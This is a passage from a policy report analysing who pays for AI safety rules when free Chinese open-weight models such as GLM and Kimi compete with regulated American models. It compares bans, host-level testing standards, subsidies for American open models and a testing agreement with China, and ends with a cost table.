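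In that example, the free model held the closed developer's price at $10, so the developer had to absorb the $0.50 cost of a safety rule. Suppose a ban removes the Chinese model, and buyers think the closed model is worth $12 more than the best open model still allowed, which hosts also sell for $1. The developer can then charge up to $13, which passes on the whole $0.50 and adds $2.50 unrelated to safety. The ban would therefore make customers pay for the safety rule and raise their price by six times what the rule costs.

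Companies that run mostly on Chinese models would lose the most. Lindy, for example, cut its costs by about 90 percent on the traffic it moved to them. Hosts would lose the business of serving those models. Startups in London or Singapore could still use them, and would have a cost advantage over American rivals. The claim that hundreds of startups would close is harder to accept, because nearly all the businesses that Ramp tracks on model-serving platforms also pay OpenAI or Anthropic, and could move their work there at a higher cost.

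Supporters of restrictions compare the Chinese models with Huawei's and ZTE's network equipment. Congress's intelligence committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and taxpayers later funded a $5 billion programme to replace it. In a joint report published in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China argue that the same could happen with AI. The committees spent seven months examining how companies such as Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool, use Chinese models. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists customer assistance, coding and taking inventory among the uses.

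The comparison holds for timing but is weak on cost. Waiting does make removal harder, because companies adapt and rename the models they download, then build them into other products. The House Homeland Security Committee writes that replacing such a model can take months of work. But Lindy changed models without having to replace physical equipment, and the example in the section on startups put the work at about $83,000. Finding the models would cost more than replacing them.

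Banning foreign open-weight models would do little for the victims of AI-assisted crime. A criminal could keep a copy of GLM-5.3 or get one from a website outside the United States. A ban would mostly restrict honest companies, whose use causes the least harm.

### Dumping and distillation

The case for trade measures rests partly on how Chinese laboratories fund their models. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that the leading developers keep operating despite heavy losses because they receive subsidised computing and money from state investment funds and state-owned shareholders. It regards the low prices as a way to build dependence, and says the laboratories have now started charging.

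Under trade law, a company is dumping when it sells a product abroad for less than it charges at home or less than the product costs to make. The importing country can add a duty to make up the difference. The importer pays that duty at the border and passes on what it can, so customers usually bear part of it.

Anti-dumping law is poorly suited to free weights. Z.ai gives them away in China too, so its home and export prices are the same. The duty is usually a percentage of the import's value, so the duty on a free download would be zero. Downloads also don't pass through customs. In 2015 a US appeals court ruled that the US International Trade Commission can block only physical goods under its unfair-imports law. The case involved digital plans for dental aligners, which a company made in Pakistan and sent to Texas electronically.

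DeepSeek made a loss in the first seven months of 2026, but its reported API margin means that it charged several times what it cost to serve its customers. Its losses came from research, training and other spending that doesn't grow with sales. If prices are judged against total cost, DeepSeek was selling too cheaply, but OpenAI and Anthropic may have been too, since on one of Zhang and colleagues' estimates they did not recover their models' loss of value in 2025. An American startup that uses DeepSeek's weights receives a gift from DeepSeek's investors, and perhaps from Chinese taxpayers.

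Dumping pays off only if the seller can raise prices later. Moonshot's demand for a share of hosts' revenue from Kimi K3 shows that a laboratory can try this with a new model. A laboratory can't do the same with GLM-5.2, because anyone can go on using its weights for free. Older models therefore limit what laboratories can charge for new ones, at least until the older models fall too far behind.

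Distillation, or training a model on a better model's answers, is the more serious complaint. On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of extracting "billions of tokens" from American models since at least late 2024, according to Bot Mutiny. TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* reports that the White House had already accused China of stealing from Anthropic in this way.

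If the accusation is right, American customers have paid for some of the research behind the free models, and regulated developers bear a cost that no safety law imposed. But a ban on using Chinese models in America would not stop the copying, because Chinese laboratories would still have the same reason to distil Claude for their customers elsewhere. Checking who opens accounts would address the problem more directly, and the American laboratories would pay for it themselves. The homeland security committee's recommendations include a separate heading on making illicit extraction more costly.

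### One standard for every model on sale

Since January 2026 the EU has applied a carbon charge at its border. Importers of steel, cement, aluminium, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity must buy certificates for the emissions from making them, at a price that follows the European permit price. They can deduct any carbon price the producer paid at home. The charge starts small and grows until 2034, as European producers lose their free permits. In the simulations that Branger and Quirion collected, such charges cut the average leakage rate from 14 percent to 6 percent.

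In 2018, California voters approved a similar law for pork, which bans its sale if the pig's mother was kept in a very small pen, wherever the farm is. Almost all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, so farmers in Iowa and North Carolina had to change their barns or give up the California market. They sued, and the Supreme Court upheld the law by five votes to four in *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023). It helped that the law treated Californian and out-of-state farmers alike.

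Farmers were legally responsible for the cost of the new pens, but shoppers paid a good part of it. Economists at the US Department of Agriculture estimated that prices for the affected cuts rose about 20 percent in California after the law took effect.

An AI version of a carbon border charge would apply to whoever sells access to a model. The hosting company Together could offer GLM-5.2 to customers in California only if someone had tested the model and published the results, and OpenAI would have to meet the same condition for its own models. If Z.ai had already done equivalent tests, Together could use them, just as a steel importer can deduct a carbon price paid abroad. A state law aimed at foreign models would face an extra legal challenge, because the pork case, National Pork Producers Council v. Ross, concerned trade between American states, and the Constitution gives Congress power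 over foreign trade.

Testing and documenting a popular model would add very little to the cost per token. At its late-June rate on OpenRouter, GLM-5.2 would handle roughly 110 trillion tokens a year, so the $1.5 million estimated earlier for testing and documenting one model would come to 1.4 cents per million tokens. If twenty hosts each did their own tests, the cost would be about 27 cents per million, so they would do better to share the results. But a host that paid for the first test would be helping all its competitors, so each might wait for another to go first. A government laboratory such as CAISI could solve that by testing the main models at taxpayers' expense.

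If hosts sold only one trillion tokens of an unpopular model a year, the same test would add $1.50 per million tokens, three times what Z.ai charged for output from GLM-5.3-Flash. Hosts would stop offering most small models, and startups that relied on them would have to find alternatives. A size threshold like those in the state laws would avoid this but would leave some models untested.

Under a common standard, regulated developers could pass the cost of safety work on to customers, as in the earlier example with identical buyers, because hosts would have to bear that cost too. Customers would get the safety work they paid for, since every model they could buy would have met the same conditions.

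In 2025 the Trump administration considered making hosts liable for breaches, and the details of such a rule would matter a great deal to them. If a host earns $50 million a year from GLM-5.2 and faces a one-in-a-hundred chance each year of a $1 billion claim, its expected cost is $10 million a year, so it would have to charge 20 percent more to cover the risk. A small host could not survive the claim and would probably drop the model. Unlimited liability for a model that the host did not train and can't fully inspect would work much like a ban.

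Border measures work on goods such as steel and pork because officials can stop them at customs or in shops. When an insurer in Manhattan downloads GLM-5.2 and runs it on its own servers, there is no sale or hosting company for an official to block. The insurer's regulator could ask about the model during an ordinary inspection, because insurers, banks and hospitals already answer to supervisors. Such inspections would not reach a software company with twelve employees, or a criminal.

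A rule on hosts misses users who run a model themselves, and how many can do that depends on the model's size. Kimi K3 is so large that few companies can run it on their own machines. Most users of the strongest free models will need a host or rented chips, so the rule has its best coverage where the danger is greatest. Someone who rents chips and loads the weights himself still avoids it, unless the law also makes cloud companies check what their customers run. Cloud companies would charge for those checks, and honest customers would object to the inspection. The rule will never cover people who run weaker models on a laptop.

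### Paying for American open models

A government can also subsidize domestic models, at taxpayers' expense, to help them compete with free Chinese ones. The US Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 took this approach to climate policy by giving tax credits to clean energy producers instead of charging polluters. Such a subsidy doesn't raise domestic producers' costs, so it gives buyers no reason to switch to foreign suppliers.

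The House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) describes the November investigation into whether companies have to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones. The joint report concluded that the United States lacks a competitive open-weight alternative at the price the market demands, and its first set of recommendations is to build one. The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* reports that two senior House Republicans have also urged President Trump to back low-cost American models.

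In a smaller step, Congress advanced the Open-Source AI Leadership Act on 1 September 2026. The bill aims to increase the use of American open models and publicise the risks of models from foreign adversaries, according to Global Times' *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks* (2026) and The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, considers the bill a sign of anxiety. Publicising the risks costs taxpayers very little, but companies that chose DeepSeek to cut their AI costs by nine-tenths have probably already heard about them.

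Training competitive models would cost more. At $200 million a model, the figure used earlier for a new developer's first attempt, two models a year would cost $400 million. That is a large subsidy, but the $5 billion spent on replacing Huawei's and ZTE's equipment would pay for more than twelve years of it. The government could make safety tests before each release a condition of the subsidy.

The Manhattan Institute proposes a trade that needs no subsidy. The leading laboratories have asked Congress for an antitrust safe harbour, which would let them cooperate against theft, distillation and other security threats without fear of prosecution as a cartel. Under the proposal, a laboratory that used the safe harbour would have to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passed an independent risk evaluation.

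The laboratories would pay through lost sales, with the amount depending on how old the published models are. If a frontier model kept losing half its share of revenue every twelve weeks, it would have about a sixteenth of its original share after 48 weeks, so publishing it then would cost little in direct sales. It would still compete with the laboratory's newer cheap models. Laboratories also fear that rivals would distil the published models, which the Manhattan Institute gives as one reason they don't publish even their old ones.

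A model released after a year would be about six months behind the best Chinese one, so a startup that wants the strongest free model would still choose Kimi. A model released after three months would beat the Chinese models but cost its developer much more. The safe harbour is optional, and the laboratories may well decide it isn't worth that cost.

Customers could also be worse off, because companies allowed to share information about security threats have more opportunity to coordinate on prices or release dates. The Manhattan Institute calls the arrangement a minimal market intervention. Cheap open models would make it harder for the laboratories to overcharge.

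A good American open model would also lower what developers can charge for closed models, just as a Chinese one does. Regulated developers would have to absorb more of their safety costs under a subsidy for open models than under a ban, which lets them pass those costs to customers. The public would gain a free model tested before release, but criminals would gain another set of weights whose safeguards they can remove.

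### Agreeing standards with China

None of the measures so far puts a duty on Z.ai, the only company that can test GLM before anyone downloads it. An agreement with the Chinese government could. Banking offers a precedent. In the 1980s, American and British regulators worried that Japanese banks, which held much less capital, were taking business from their own countries' banks. The Basel Accord of 1988 set a common minimum of 8 percent of a bank's risk-weighted lending, and banks in every member country had to raise the money to meet it. One of the climate simulation studies likewise found that leakage through lost sales would almost vanish if China joined the European effort.

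If a common testing duty covered Moonshot and Z.ai, they would pay for their own tests. They charge nothing for their weights, so they would need to recover the cost from API customers, licence fees or investors. Two weeks of testing before release, as Z.ai did for GLM-5.3, would be a modest start. American developers would find it easier to raise their prices, as they do when every seller has the same cost.

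Beijing has some reason to agree, since attackers can use GLM-5.3 against Chinese companies as easily as American ones. China also already requires security assessments for public AI services and has drafted export controls on technology for generating malicious code. But it has reasons to refuse too. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that China's State Council wants an open-source ecosystem with "international influence", which slower releases would not help. After the DeepSeek order, the foreign ministry accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security".

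Any government can download an open-weight model and test it, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, whereas nobody outside OpenAI can fully check its closed models. A treaty inspector could find out whether an open-weight model's safeguards work, but not how much computing power was used to train it or whether the developer tested it before release. Because inspection happens after publication, a failed test could delay only the next model.

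An agreement would need a way to deal with developers in countries that stayed out. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, gave countries a reason to join by banning members from importing those chemicals from non-members. Members of an AI agreement could let hosts serve only models from developers who accept the standard. This still wouldn't stop private downloads or remove weights already in circulation.

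### Who pays for each measure

The table shows who might pay for each of the five measures. "Measured" means someone has observed the cost, in AI or in the industry named. "Modelled" means the cost comes from an economic model or a worked example with assumed figures. "Argued" means the reasoning is plausible but nobody has reliably estimated the cost.

| Party | Exempt open models at home | Ban or restrict Chinese models | One standard for hosts and sellers | Fund or reward American open models | Common standard with China |
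|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulated developers | Closed ones still pay for their duties (argued) | Gain, because they can raise prices (modelled) | Pay first but pass on more of the cost (modelled) | Absorb more of their costs; lose some sales of old models (modelled) | Pass on more of the cost (modelled) |
| New developers | Save the cost of the duties if they publish (modelled) | Gain customers; lose free models to adapt (argued) | Spread the same tests over fewer sales (modelled) | Gain if the subsidy covers them; otherwise face a subsidised rival (argued) | Duties stay, but foreign rivals share them (argued) |
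| Application startups | Little change (argued) | Lose savings like Lindy's 90 percent (measured at one company) | Cents per million tokens for popular models, dollars for rare ones (modelled) | Gain a cheaper American option (argued) | Slightly higher prices (modelled) |
| Hosts | No cost (argued) | Lose the business of serving Chinese models (argued) | Pay for tests, records and any liability (modelled) | Gain models to sell (argued) | Check that developers accept the standard (argued) |
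| Deployers | Take on the safety checks that developers skip (argued) | Search their products and replace what they find (argued) | Higher prices, as with a 20 percent rise for pork (measured in California) | Labour of switching models (argued) | Slightly higher prices (modelled) |
| Taxpayers | Nothing directly (argued) | Possible replacement costs; $5 billion for Huawei and ZTE (measured in telecoms) | Regulators' staff and any public testing (argued) | The whole subsidy, but nothing for the safe harbour (modelled) | Negotiators and inspectors (argued) |
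| Third parties | Harm that the duties would have prevented (argued) | Harm from criminals who keep their copies (argued) | Less harm through hosts; no change from private copies (argued) | Harm from one more set of weights, reduced by testing (argued) | Less harm from new models; no change from old ones (argued) |
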